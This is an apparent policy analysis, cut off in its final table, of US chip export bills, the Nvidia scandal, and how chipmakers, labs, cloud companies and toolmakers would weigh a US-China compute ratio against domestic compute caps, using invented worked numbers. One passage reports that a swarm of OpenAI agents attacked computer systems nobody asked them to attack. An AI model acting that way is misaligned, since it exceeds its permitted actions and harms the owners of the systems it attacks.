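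Scott was nearly as harsh. If advanced chips were reaching China, he said, "that door must be slammed shut" (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). He also mentioned reports that Chinese developers were using American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, and asked whether companies could be trusted with such sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight".

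Scott had approved the three bills shortly before the hearing began, so nothing Huang said that morning can have persuaded him. The weeks of scandal before the hearing are a more likely reason for his approval. The hearing may still have made it harder for Scott, or anyone else, to back out.

Huang's resistance to the bills had also softened, at least in public. Banks recalled Nvidia's lobbying against GAIN AI and asked him, "and now you're saying you're for it?" If Huang is now willing to accept some form of control, AI OVERWATCH would be an easy one to support, since it mainly bans sales that Nvidia can't make anyway.

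### What the White House wants

By December 5 the White House had not publicly backed the three bills. Trump has been friendly to Nvidia, but not consistently. He allowed H200 sales and helped Huang get his job back, yet his administration kept the Blackwell ban and issued the November rule on overseas data centres. During the Senate hearing he wrote that the federal investigation of Nvidia should be "strong, tough, and concise", and that Huang should be left to do his work if it found nothing important.

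Trump has reasons to resist a law apart from Nvidia's lobbying. Xi came to Washington in September, and Trump travelled to China in November with Lutnick. A president can offer or withhold export licences in such talks, whereas a ban in law leaves him less to bargain with. Beijing has objected to the bills, calling the July move to put them in the NDAA a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The US government also takes a cut of licensed H200 sales. Trump may have a personal stake too, since Business Standard reported that he may have gained up to $15 million on Nvidia shares after Huang's return.

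Trump's officials seem to disagree. In mid-November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said of the chip curbs, "We just need them enforced" (quoted in Stanciuc 2026, *Bessent on AI chip curbs*). That sounds like an argument against new laws. But three days after the article appeared, the government issued a much tighter rule on overseas data centres, written by the Treasury and the National Security Council. If Nvidia's influence ran mainly through Lutnick's Commerce Department, the company would have had less influence once other departments took over the drafting.

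Trump is still unlikely to sponsor a compute ratio. Mills reports that Trump has rejected joint AI safety arrangements with China and said the United States would not "put on brakes for AI". Unless he changes his mind, companies won't have to take a position on a real proposal while he is president.

Trump could risk vetoing the NDAA to stop the chip bills, but when he vetoed the defence bill in December 2020, Congress overrode him within ten days. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) suggests that this time he may have to bargain. Some Republicans also seem ready to defy him. Political Wire reported that Senator Tom Cotton would push the Nvidia investigation even if it implicated Trump.

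### Why Congress moved this time

In both 2025 and 2026, senators got chip limits into their version of the NDAA, and Nvidia asked the White House to help remove them. The 2025 limits were dropped in the final negotiations, but the 2026 limits had survived them as of December 5. Nvidia lobbied hard in both years, so something other than the amount of lobbying must explain the difference.

The scandal fits the timing best. Johnson announced his consensus on the day Huang resigned, and Scott first signalled support publicly three weeks later. International Business Times' *Bipartisan Efforts To Restrict Chinese Access To Advanced AI Tech* (2026) also linked the growing support in both parties to the scandal. The scandal can't explain how the bills got into the NDAA in July, four months earlier, but more likely explains why nobody took them out. Anyone who can quietly withhold consent has an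 advantage in the final negotiations, but by late November using that advantage to help Nvidia had become politically dangerous.

Banks had also written a bill that was harder for the White House to oppose. He presents AI OVERWATCH as reinforcing Trump's own policy, so a Republican can vote for it without rebuking the president. GAIN AI would have added a new burden that the administration didn't want. This difference existed before the scandal, and it may have been enough to save at least AI OVERWATCH.

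Democrats won both houses in the November 3 midterm elections and take control in January, so they would write the next bill if the current ones fail. The elections matter less for whether a bill can pass, because chip limits already had support from both parties. Republicans have a few weeks left to pass their own version.

Beijing also made it easier for members of Congress to vote for limits. It was blocking most H200 imports, so limits would not cost Nvidia much immediate revenue. If China had been buying $20 billion of American chips a quarter, Nvidia would have had a stronger economic case and probably more allies.

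It is hard to say how much Nvidia's lobbying achieved, even when the company was winning. In December 2025 Nvidia and the president wanted the same thing, so GAIN AI might have failed without any lobbying. Lobbying may have had more effect on the details of the 2026 bills. H200 sales remain possible and the rules on servicing machines are looser. Companies had reason to want both changes, but lawmakers had their own reasons, such as keeping Trump's support and avoiding a fight with the Dutch government.

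Nvidia might not gain from defeating the bills now. Warren, who is in line to chair the Banking Committee in January, supports all three and has called for a halt to Nvidia's sales of advanced chips to China. If negotiators dropped AI OVERWATCH this month, she could propose a bill that bans the H200 too.

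## What would a compute ratio cost or earn each kind of firm?

No government has proposed a compute ratio, so no company has had to estimate publicly what one would be worth to it. But companies' interests are clear enough to rank some possible deals with simple arithmetic. The ratio often matters less to them than how high the ceiling is and who may sell chips to China.

### An example with invented numbers

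Suppose the United States starts with 100 units of compute and China with 20. An agreement sets an American ceiling, *U*, and a ratio, *r*, so China's ceiling is *U/r*. American chipmakers supply all of the new American chips and a share, *s*, of the new Chinese ones. If both countries fill their ceilings and nobody replaces old chips, the chipmakers sell

(*U* − 100) + *s*(*U/r* − 20)

units. The first part is growth in the United States, and the second is the American share of growth in China.

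| Case | US | China | Sales if *s* = 0.5 | Sales if *s* = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 250 | 50 | 165 | 150 |
| High ceiling, parity | 250 | 250 | 265 | 150 |
| Low ceiling, parity | 120 | 120 | 70 | 20 |
| Low ceiling, five to one | 120 | 24 | 22 | 20 |

These numbers are all invented, but the H200 trade briefly brought *s* close to 0.5. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in its latest quarter, which would be roughly 89,000 H200s at the price of about $27,000 reportedly offered to Chinese buyers. *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), from CNAS, another Washington think tank, estimated that Chinese factories would make the equivalent of 390,000 H200s in 2026, or about 98,000 a quarter. Nvidia has since stopped its licensed shipments, so *s* is now near zero apart from smuggling.

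### Chipmakers care most about the ceiling

If the ceiling is high and American chipmakers win half of China's new orders, parity raises their sales from 165 to 265. If they are barred from selling to China, parity earns them nothing extra, because Chinese factories get all the new business. A chipmaker therefore has no reason to support parity unless China catches up by buying American chips.

A low ceiling would hurt chipmakers more than any ratio could. They would sell 150 units under the high ceiling even if China could add nothing, but only 120 under the low ceiling even if China had parity and bought every new chip from them. At parity with *s* = 0.5, the American ceiling would have to be at least 183 for chipmakers to do as well as they would with no agreement.

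Replacement sales would moderate these results but not change their order. If companies replaced a fifth of their chips each year, chipmakers would sell 75 units a year under the high ceiling with parity, and 26 under the low ceiling at five to one. Once both countries had reached their ceilings, replacement sales would be the chipmakers' only remaining income.

Washington can't set *s* alone, because Beijing also decides what Chinese companies may buy. AsiaOne reported in November that several large Chinese internet companies had each received only about 10,000 H200s in recent months, although Washington had approved far more. James had concluded in August that Chinese-made chips were cornering the home market. A chipmaker that supported a treaty to win Chinese orders would depend on Beijing to keep allowing them for as long as the treaty lasted.

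### When factories are already full

The formula assumes that chipmakers can make as many chips as the ceilings allow. Suppose instead that they can make only 165 units, which is what they would sell with no agreement. Under the high ceiling with parity, customers would want 265. Chinese demand would then raise the price of chips, but chipmakers couldn't sell any more. They would need to charge 61% more per unit to earn as much as they would from selling 265 at the old price, and some of the increase would go to TSMC and the memory makers, whose capacity is scarce.

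American buyers would lose. If China bought all 115 of the American chips it wanted, only 50 would be left for the United States. China would then finish with 250 units and the United States with 150, under a treaty meant to produce parity.

This is an extreme version of a real trade-off between making chips for China and making them for American buyers. Institute for Progress' *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) examined the three things every advanced AI chip needs: processed silicon wafers, fast memory, and the packaging that joins them. In March 2026 all three were in short supply, and some customers were offering TSMC double the normal price for wafers. The H200 uses the same memory stacks as the B200, one of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, so making 100,000 H200s for China could delay about 75,000 B200s. Because the B200 is much faster, the United States would then lose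 1.7 times as much computing power as China gained.

The same IFP analysis found only weak evidence that selling H200s already in stock would leave fewer chips for American buyers. Combined sales of the H100 and H200 fell from 791,000 in one quarter of 2024 to 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025 as customers moved to newer chips. IFP supports export controls, which makes this concession more credible.

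Nvidia's recent results also fit the fixed-production case. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November rule on overseas data centres could cut the company's data centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year. But according to Technopolis News, Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, said a backlog of orders for newer chips would protect total revenue, though she had an obvious reason to reassure investors.

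Under a low ceiling, factory capacity would no longer limit sales. Chipmakers able to make 165 units could sell only 70, or 22, and would probably also have to cut their prices.

### Parity through cuts

The low ceiling of 120 units is hard to classify as growth or a cut. It lets the United States grow from its starting 100 units, so China reaches parity through sales, but it is 130 units below the 250 American companies would have had without an agreement. Companies that have already ordered chips and signed data centre leases would probably compare the ceiling with their plans and call it a cut.

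Strictly, parity through cuts means a ceiling below 100 units. Suppose each country may have 60. American companies must then give up 40 units, and China may add 40. With *s* = 0.5 the formula gives −20, which can't be a sales figure but reflects the 40 surplus American units. If the treaty let American companies sell those used chips to China, the chips could fill all 40 units China may add, and chipmakers would sell China nothing new. If the treaty required American companies to destroy the surplus chips, chipmakers could sell China up to 20 units. Chipmakers would therefore have a reason to favour destruction, while the chips' owners would want to sell them.

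At 20 units each, American companies would give up four-fifths of their compute and China would add nothing. Chipmakers could sell only replacement chips, and for some years companies could probably get even those from the surplus.

### A lab has to weigh compute against the lead

A frontier lab wants compute for itself, and how much it can get depends roughly on how much the United States has. It may also value America's lead over China, because Chinese labs are competitors or because it fears what China's government would do with better AI.

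A five-to-one compute ratio gives a lead of more months under a ceiling than with no agreement. If China's effective compute grows tenfold a year, as in the earlier estimate, China closes a five-to-one gap in about 8 months without an agreement. Once both countries have reached a ceiling, effective compute grows only through better algorithms, at fourfold a year, and China needs about 14 months to close the same gap.

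We can give the lab a score equal to the units of American compute plus the months of lead multiplied by the value the lab places on each month.

| Case | US compute | Lead in months | Score if a month is worth 5 units | 15 units | 30 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 250 | 8 | 292 | 376 | 502 |
| High ceiling, parity | 250 | 0 | 250 | 250 | 250 |
| Low ceiling, five to one | 120 | 14 | 190 | 329 | 538 |
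| Low ceiling, parity | 120 | 0 | 120 | 120 | 120 |

A lab that cares little about the lead prefers the high ceiling with parity to the low ceiling at five to one. The preference reverses for labs that value a month of lead at more than about 9 units. Above about 23 units, a lab prefers the low ceiling at five to one even to no agreement, which would give it more than twice as much compute. Twenty-three units is a very high value to put on a month, almost a quarter of all the compute the United States has at the start. No lab has published how much it values a month of lead.

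China would have little reason to accept that deal, which leaves it with 24 units when it could have 50 without signing anything. The 14-month estimate is also uncertain, since distillation could shorten the lead and a lack of compute for experiments in China could lengthen it.

Any lab that values the lead at all would rank low-ceiling parity last. High-ceiling parity is harder to judge, because China would be allowed 250 units but might not be able to get them. If American chipmakers couldn't sell to China and Chinese factories couldn't make up the difference, China might stay at 50 units. The lab would then keep a five-to-one lead despite the agreed parity, while chipmakers would miss out on the 115 units of sales that made the deal attractive to them. So even a lab and a chipmaker that both accepted high-ceiling parity would probably still disagree about *s*.

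### Cloud companies could earn more from less

A low ceiling leaves cloud companies with less compute to rent out but also makes compute scarcer. Suppose a unit rents for 1 a year and costs 0.6 a year to own and run (these numbers are invented too). With 250 units, cloud companies together make an annual profit of 100. With 120 units, they make the same profit if rents rise 43%, to 1.43.

An increase of that size is plausible. According to the Institute for Progress, the typical price of renting an H200 rose from about $3.20 an hour at the end of 2024 to $4.00 at the end of 2025. Chips normally get cheaper to rent as they age, and this 25% rise came while total compute was still growing quickly. Under a ceiling, rents might rise much further, unless customers switched to smaller models or gave up some uses of AI.

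The benefits would go mainly to companies that already own chips. They would have the existing 100 units and could compete for the other 20, while a new cloud company would have almost no room to grow. An established cloud company could therefore do well under a low ceiling that would badly hurt a chipmaker's growth. It would do worse if it had already borrowed to build data centres it could no longer fill.

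The ratio affects cloud companies mostly through Chinese customers. Under a ceiling of 24 units, Chinese companies would badly want to rent compute abroad. An American cloud company could serve them from Malaysia without using up any of China's allowance if the treaty counted chips by location, but it would lose that business if the treaty counted them by user.

The November rule counts by user and also requires overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies to identify their end users (Tang 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*). A treaty inspector would need records of that kind. Nvidia had already set a 51% non-Chinese quota for its overseas cloud partners (Downing 2026, *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*). The black-market price of a rack of B300s, another Blackwell chip, had surged to $2.8 million. Scarcity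 on that scale makes Chinese customers very profitable for any cloud company still allowed to serve them.

### Toolmakers want China to make its own chips

Toolmakers gain when chip factories expand, whoever owns them. Under the high ceiling with parity, Chinese factories would have to make 115 units if Chinese companies buy half their new chips from American chipmakers, and 230 if they can't buy any. A toolmaker that may sell to China would prefer the larger number, so it wants *s* to be low, while a chipmaker wants it to be high. A toolmaker barred from China also wants *s* to be high, because TSMC then makes more of the chips and needs more machines.

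In this example, China would need a huge expansion to come close to making 230 units. CNAS based its estimate of Chinese production partly on a shortage of fast memory, and warned that output could be much higher if China solved that problem. Foreign chipmaking machines would help a great deal. If negotiators agreed to parity and banned chip sales, they would still have to decide whether China could buy those machines, and that decision would largely determine whether China ever reached parity.

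A low ceiling on total compute could hurt toolmakers even more than chipmakers, at least at first. Chipmakers can sell chips as long as total compute is growing, but toolmakers depend on factories increasing their yearly output. If existing factories can already make 60 units a year and a treaty leaves room for only 20 more in total, factories don't need new machines for AI chips.

Demand for other chips would limit the damage to TSMC. The research firm SemiAnalysis expected AI to take about 60% of TSMC's most advanced wafer output in 2026 and 86% in 2027, with companies such as Apple and Qualcomm using the rest. Under a low ceiling, TSMC could offer them the freed capacity. That would keep its factories busy, but TSMC would not need to buy more machines as soon.

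### The H200 volume limit

The closest thing to a compute ratio in American law is the January 2026 rule on H200 exports. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) requires an exporter to show that the total processing performance (TPP) going to China and Macau will be "no more than 50 percent of the aggregate TPP shipped" to American customers for use in the United States. The comparison covers only "the same advanced computing commodities", so the rule is narrower than the common description of it as limiting China to half of US sales. The period compared runs from the chip's American launch to the date of the licence application. The limit therefore applies to each model's cumulative sales and doesn't reset each year.

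A limit of this kind can't hold a ratio of total compute steady. Suppose 10 of America's 100 units of compute are H200s. China may buy 5, which takes it from 20 units to 25, and the overall ratio is four to one. If American companies then grow to 250 units by buying only newer chips, China's H200 allowance is still 5. If China adds nothing else, the ratio becomes ten to one. Under a five-to-one compute ratio, China could have grown to 50 units.

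American companies have mostly stopped buying H200s. CNAS estimated that they had bought about 1.7 million of the two million sold, which would allow China 850,000, or about 890,000 if AMD's comparable MI325X is included. It expected that number to change little while total American compute kept growing about threefold a year.

The rule also places no ceiling on American companies, and it counts only the chips China imports under licence, not those it makes, smuggles or rents abroad. It covers any chip already on sale in the United States that falls below certain limits on processing power and memory speed, and each model has its own 50% allowance. CNAS calculated that China could buy the equivalent of 2.3 million H200s if the administration licensed every eligible model.

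Lawyers could still argue about how to apply the 50% limit. Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026), a law firm's guide, says the limit applies to chips "exported under the license". A literal reading would give each licence the full allowance, so 21 licences could permit 21 times as many chips. The regulation doesn't include those words, and its preamble refers to aggregate shipments of the product. IAPS's *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s*, from a think tank that studies AI policy, also compares total sales to China with total American sales since launch, and gets a limit of about 900,000 chips.

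The licensing records fit that reading. In November the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) published the government's decisions on Nvidia's and AMD's applications. By May 11, officials had approved 879,868 chips across 21 applications, according to ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). The companies had asked for more than 3.4 million. The approved total is very close to CNAS's estimate of the limit, which suggests that officials treated the limit as one allowance for all licences. The match may be a coincidence, though, since the Institute for Progress put the limit anywhere between 787,000 and a million H200s.

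A limit on each buyer seems to have been weaker. In March the administration was considering capping each Chinese company at 75,000 chips, according to PC Gamer's *In yet another twist in the US China chip export fiasco*. The records show 75,000 for Alibaba but 150,000 for Tencent and its subsidiaries, so officials either dropped the idea or counted subsidiaries separately.

The rule's supply conditions may matter more than the 50%. Exporters must certify that sales to China won't delay any American order or use factory capacity that would otherwise serve American customers. These conditions in effect forbid exports in the fixed-production case and allow them when chips are plentiful. CNAS thought no exporter could credibly certify this while factories were oversubscribed, but officials approved hundreds of thousands of chips anyway. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear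 Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that Jeffrey Kessler had pressed staff to speed up approvals. Chips already in stock could have met the conditions more easily than new ones, so the approvals don't prove that officials ignored the conditions.

Unlike a treaty, which would bind both governments at least on paper, the H200 rule binds neither. CNAS called it "a statement of current policy, rather than a hard constraint", because the administration can approve sales above the limit, and Beijing never agreed to the rule.

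In one respect, the H200 rule works like a compute ratio with no fixed ceiling, since sales at home make room for sales to China. Under the rule, chipmakers can sell one chip to China for every two of the same model they sell to American customers. Under a five-to-one compute ratio, every 100 units added in the United States would let China add 20. With *s* = 0.5, American chipmakers would supply 10 of those 20, giving them a second reason to want American companies to keep buying.

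## Would firms resist a cap at home more than parity with China?

No AI company has had to say publicly whether it would prefer a legal cap on its own compute or parity between the United States and China, so the answer has to rest on how companies behaved in related fights, mainly over state AI laws and proposals to slow AI down. Those fights suggest that chipmakers and cloud companies would resist a cap on American chips much harder than parity. Anthropic would probably resist parity harder than any of the limits it has discussed for itself.

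Parity here means parity reached by selling chips to China, since reaching it by cutting US compute would already include a cap at home. Firms' resistance would also depend on the kind of cap. A cloud company that would fight hard against a ceiling on chips might hardly notice a rule that made labs wait 60 days before using a new model in their research.

Companies may soon have to take a position on domestic limits. According to Hendrix, Elizabeth Warren, who is in line to chair the Banking Committee, said at Huang's Senate hearing that "we need to rein in unlimited development of artificial intelligence" and promised to fight for this in the next Congress. She did not say whether she meant limiting compute.

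### How companies treated much weaker rules

The main state AI bills that companies have fought used compute only to decide which models the rules covered, not to cap it. California's SB 1047 would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. Developers would have had to write safety plans, be able to shut a model down, and hold back any model that carried an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, while Elon Musk supported it. Anthropic asked for amendments, got many of them, and then said the benefits probably outweighed the costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

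A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which mainly makes large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Anthropic endorsed it. In June 2025 New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have barred the release of models with an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December only after negotiating changes that brought it closer to SB 53.

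So disclosure requirements survived, but provisions that could stop a release did not. A compute cap would interfere with companies more than anything in SB 1047, so they would presumably fight it harder. But companies also objected to SB 1047 because it exposed them to lawsuits and because they feared a different set of rules in every state, and a federal cap could avoid both problems.

Companies also tried to stop states from regulating AI at all. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on state AI laws. The Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta pushed for the ban. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Supporters then failed to get a ban into the same defence bill that the GAIN AI Act was dropped from.

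Amodei campaigned against the 2025 ban. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage in which he still says any federal law should be mostly "a floor rather than a ceiling". He also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they obey the law. A company that wanted federal regulation mainly as protection from the states and the courts would have asked for a ceiling and for less liability.

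### Comparing the money

Leading the Future, a political committee that opposes state-by-state AI regulation, started in August 2025 and said it had raised $125 million by the end of the year. Its main backers were the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI president Greg Brockman, and Brockman's wife, Anna. The committee's first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. The New York Times reported in February 2026 that Meta was preparing to spend $65 million on state elections.

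These sums are far larger than the nearly $10.5 million that CBS News counted for the chip sales campaign, but that money went to lobbying, a different kind of spending. We can learn little from lobbying totals about which fight matters more. Nvidia spent about $5 million on lobbying in 2025 and Meta spent over $24 million in 2024, but Meta's total covers everything it lobbies on, including child safety and taxes.

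The closest match in election money on the other side is Anthropic's $20 million gift to Public First Action, compared with about $190 million for Leading the Future and Meta together. These are sums raised or planned, and the committees may have spent different amounts in 2026. The money also concerns AI regulation much more than chip exports.

Any one company's preferences are harder to infer, because different people paid for the fights over state AI laws and chip exports. Andreessen Horowitz and Meta don't sell chips to China, so their spending can't show that they would prefer parity to a cap. OpenAI is more useful because it had a stake in both fights. It went quiet on chip exports while its president, Greg Brockman, was helping to pay for a campaign against state AI laws. Brockman gave the money personally, but the contrast still suggests that OpenAI's leaders cared more about rules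 at home.

The election spending doesn't seem to have worked well. Transformer, an AI policy publication, judged after the November 2026 elections that the industry's campaign groups had done poorly and groups favouring AI safety had done well.

### What a cap would strand

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed to more than $3 trillion in future spending by late October 2026, by Bloomberg's count. The total covers data centres, equipment, energy and leases of up to 30 years, along with some items unrelated to AI. The companies would owe much of this money to landlords and suppliers even if Congress stopped them from filling the buildings with chips.

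If a ceiling on chips made a tenth of those commitments useless, the five companies would lose about $300 billion. Nvidia would need more than three years of sales to China to bring in that much, even if China again supplied a fifth of its revenue. Parity through sales would cost the five companies much less. They might pay more for chips and wait longer for them.

OpenAI and Anthropic have signed long contracts to rent compute. A lab that agreed to lease a data centre and then could not use all the chips in it would be in a similar position to the cloud companies.

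However, this argument applies only to a ceiling on chips. Under a limit on training runs or a waiting period, firms could still use their data centres to serve customers, so the $3 trillion is a reason to expect fierce resistance to a chip ceiling but not to these other caps.

### What the calls for a slowdown actually endorse

The main evidence that firms would not strongly resist a cap at home is that the heads of the largest labs have asked for limits on their own companies, though none of them has asked for a ceiling on chips.

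| Who | What they endorsed |
|---|---|
| 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, July 2026 | US support for an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic, September and November 2026 | Outside evaluators inside labs, mandatory testing, government power to block training or release, and a wait before a much stronger model helps build the next one |
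| Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI, November 2026 | Limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, with labs proving their safeguards before each step up |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind, September and November 2026 | The direction of Amodei's September essay, then a global pact on the principle that humans must always control AI |
| Elon Musk, SpaceX, September 2026 | The direction of Amodei's September essay |

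The employees' letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asks for the ability to slow down, but not for a slowdown yet. Its signatories warned that companies and countries are under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" their progress. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan. The AI Daily Brief also lists Amodei as a signatory. Most were ordinary staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other labs, and were not speaking for their employers.

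Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, which could outrun people's ability to control it. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had that summer attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training" and argued that the United States could do it without losing its lead. He added that some kinds of coordination between companies are legally difficult without government support. So a lab might refuse to slow down alone and still welcome a law that slowed everyone.

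In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and outlined the legislation he wanted, including a wait that would begin at 60 to 90 days. Altman and Brockman published their own proposal the same day. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* supports limits on superintelligence but also calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI." VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that Altman and Hassabis had also backed Amodei's September essay. They also report that the labs signed a voluntary accord at the White House on September 29, but that no new law had followed by early December.

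Anthropic has accepted two limits without waiting for a law. It will not use a new frontier model for research into stronger models during the first 14 days after training, and it delayed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that a 14-day wait at every step would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. He estimates that the six-week delay would set it back by two or three days, because research continues in the meantime.

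Investors didn't seem worried, as Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after the announcement, according to Michael Parekh's newsletter, which cited Reuters. The mathematician Olle Häggström had compared Amodei's September plan to slowing a car from 90 to 50 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, but after reading the details he decided that 85 would have been more accurate than 50 (Häggström 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). These commitments show some willingness to go first, but they restrict Anthropic too little to show how it would treat a limit that harmed its business.

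Anthropic may have had a harder test in June 2026. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said the company refused to pull back a model after the government found that people could bypass the model's safeguards. He said the government put Anthropic under export controls within two hours (Stan 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*). This is only Michael's account, and his department is in a dispute with the company. Even if he is right, a company can object to a sudden order and still want a law. Amodei's November proposal would let the government block models, but only through a defined process that prevents arbitrary decisions.

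### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan obvious "regulatory capture", meaning established companies would use regulation to keep competitors out. He argued that testing and audits are fixed costs that a big lab with one family of models can afford but a business with many small custom models can't.

People who want regulation have raised a similar worry. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, rejects President Trump's view that no regulation is needed, but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design the rules. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei proposed slowing the race down.

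Amodei's earlier proposals answer part of Sacks's objection. In June 2026 he suggested mandatory testing only for models trained with more than 10^25 operations by developers that had over $500 million in AI revenue or spent over $1 billion on AI research, according to BestHub. If those thresholds also applied to the November plan, most companies with small custom models would be exempt. But a well-funded challenger that spent over $1 billion a year on AI research and had few customers would still be covered, and it would have the same fixed costs as Anthropic with much less revenue to pay them.

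Whether a limit protects the leaders depends a great deal on what it limits.

**Total chips.** The charge of capture is strongest against a cap on the number of chips in the country. Established companies would keep their chips, and a new lab would have to buy or rent capacity from them. As in the earlier example, cloud companies could charge more rent, and chipmakers would lose the most.

A ceiling on the compute used to train any one model would help challengers catch up, since the leader couldn't extend its lead by training a larger one. The leader would keep its customers, data and unpublished methods. Chipmakers would lose some orders for huge training clusters, but labs could use the chips to run finished models. Models would still improve as algorithms became more efficient, so stopping progress would require lowering the ceiling over time.

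Anthropic's 14-day wait applies to models that advance the frontier. A competitor that is behind could therefore use its newest model immediately if it were no stronger than Anthropic's. A law worded the same way would burden the leader most, which is hard to reconcile with regulatory capture. But if the law applied the wait to any model much stronger than a company's own previous one, followers would have to wait too.

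*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes capping the share of a lab's compute that goes into making models more capable. In the paper's illustration, that share falls from about 66% to 20%, while the share serving customers rises from 19% to 51%. No chip would sit idle, and a lab could serve about 2.7 times as many customers with the same chips, although prices would probably fall if every lab did this at once. Chipmakers and cloud companies would have little reason to object at first. Labs would find the cap much harder to accept, because research is how they expect to stay ahead of each other.

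The last two kinds of cap are more politically promising than a ceiling on chips, because they don't unite the whole supply chain against them. But they would do less to fix a compute ratio, since neither limits how much compute a country may own.

### Would American limits let China win?

The common argument against any domestic limit is that China would keep going. OpenAI used it in March 2025, when it asked the Trump administration for relief from state AI laws and warned that China was catching up. The argument has some force, but its strength depends on the length of the delay.

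In July 2026 Anthropic's Tarun Chhabra put the American lead at six to nine months. Lifland estimates that a 60-to-90-day waiting period would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model and finds a delay of about four months to superintelligence. On these estimates, the United States would lose much of its lead but remain ahead. A 15% cap on capabilities research would threaten the lead more. Larsen and Dean think it would delay the fastest period of AI progress by a year, which is longer than the lead Chhabra described.

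This assumes that China wouldn't also slow down. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that it would, because American companies would have weaker models for Chinese labs to copy or steal. Anthropic's account of distillation supports this. If that account is right, China's progress depends partly on American progress, and slowing down at home would shrink the US lead less than it first appears. If Chinese labs could advance just as fast without American models to copy, Anthropic has overstated the importance of distillation. The truth may lie in between, but Anthropic can't rely fully on both its argument about distillation and the argument that slowing down at home would let China catch up.

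Mowshowitz reports Amodei arguing that America is far enough ahead of China to take reasonable precautions, and that it can restrain China in other ways, including through the three chip bills. In Amodei's view, keeping chips from China helps make a slower pace at home possible. Chip sales that brought China to parity would remove that lead, so he has more reason to resist parity than a modest domestic limit.

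### What happens when the limit binds both countries

If a company opposes American limits because it fears China, it should object less to a limit that binds China too. Amodei's public statements fit this pattern. On December 6, 2026, he wrote that the United States should pause AI development only as part of a global move that included China. He called the chances of China joining "very low" but added that "we should try", according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026). Betz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*, reports that he wanted the pause to be verifiable.

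This goes further than Amodei's November essay, in which he rejected a pause as both undesirable and infeasible. He still risks little by making the offer, because he doesn't expect anyone to accept it. EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* (2026) reports that he doubted such an agreement could last and preferred national rules, chip export controls and limits on distillation.

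A mutual pause is also very different from parity, because if both countries stopped today, American labs would still have the better models and American companies would still have most of the chips. Someone who wants to preserve that lead can support a verified freeze and still reject a treaty that lets China catch up. Amodei's statement is good evidence that he would accept a mutual limit, but it provides no evidence that he would accept parity.

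Hassabis has endorsed the idea of a global pact, while OpenAI's proposal centres on limits shared between labs. Neither has said how much compute each country should have. Lifland goes further than the labs, arguing that the United States should first pause AI research, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate.

Nvidia and AMD are not known to have taken a public position on a limit that binds both countries. Their interests suggest they would resist a mutual cap more than a purely American one. In the earlier invented example, if the United States were capped at 120 units and China were free to grow to 50, chipmakers with half of China's new orders would sell 35 units across both countries. If a treaty held China to 24, they would sell 22. A chipmaker that warned about China winning and then fought a mutual cap harder than an American one would show that its real concern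 was sales.

A mutual cap would leave cloud companies with as many empty American data centres as a unilateral one. They might worry less about Chinese competitors, and their stakes in American labs might hold more of their value, but they would still owe rent on the empty data centres.

### Which would each kind of firm resist more?

The table compares parity with China, reached through chip sales, with a cap on American chips low enough to disrupt companies' plans. The answers are inferences from each firm's record and interests.

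| Type of firm | Would resist harder | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Chipmakers | The ceiling | High |
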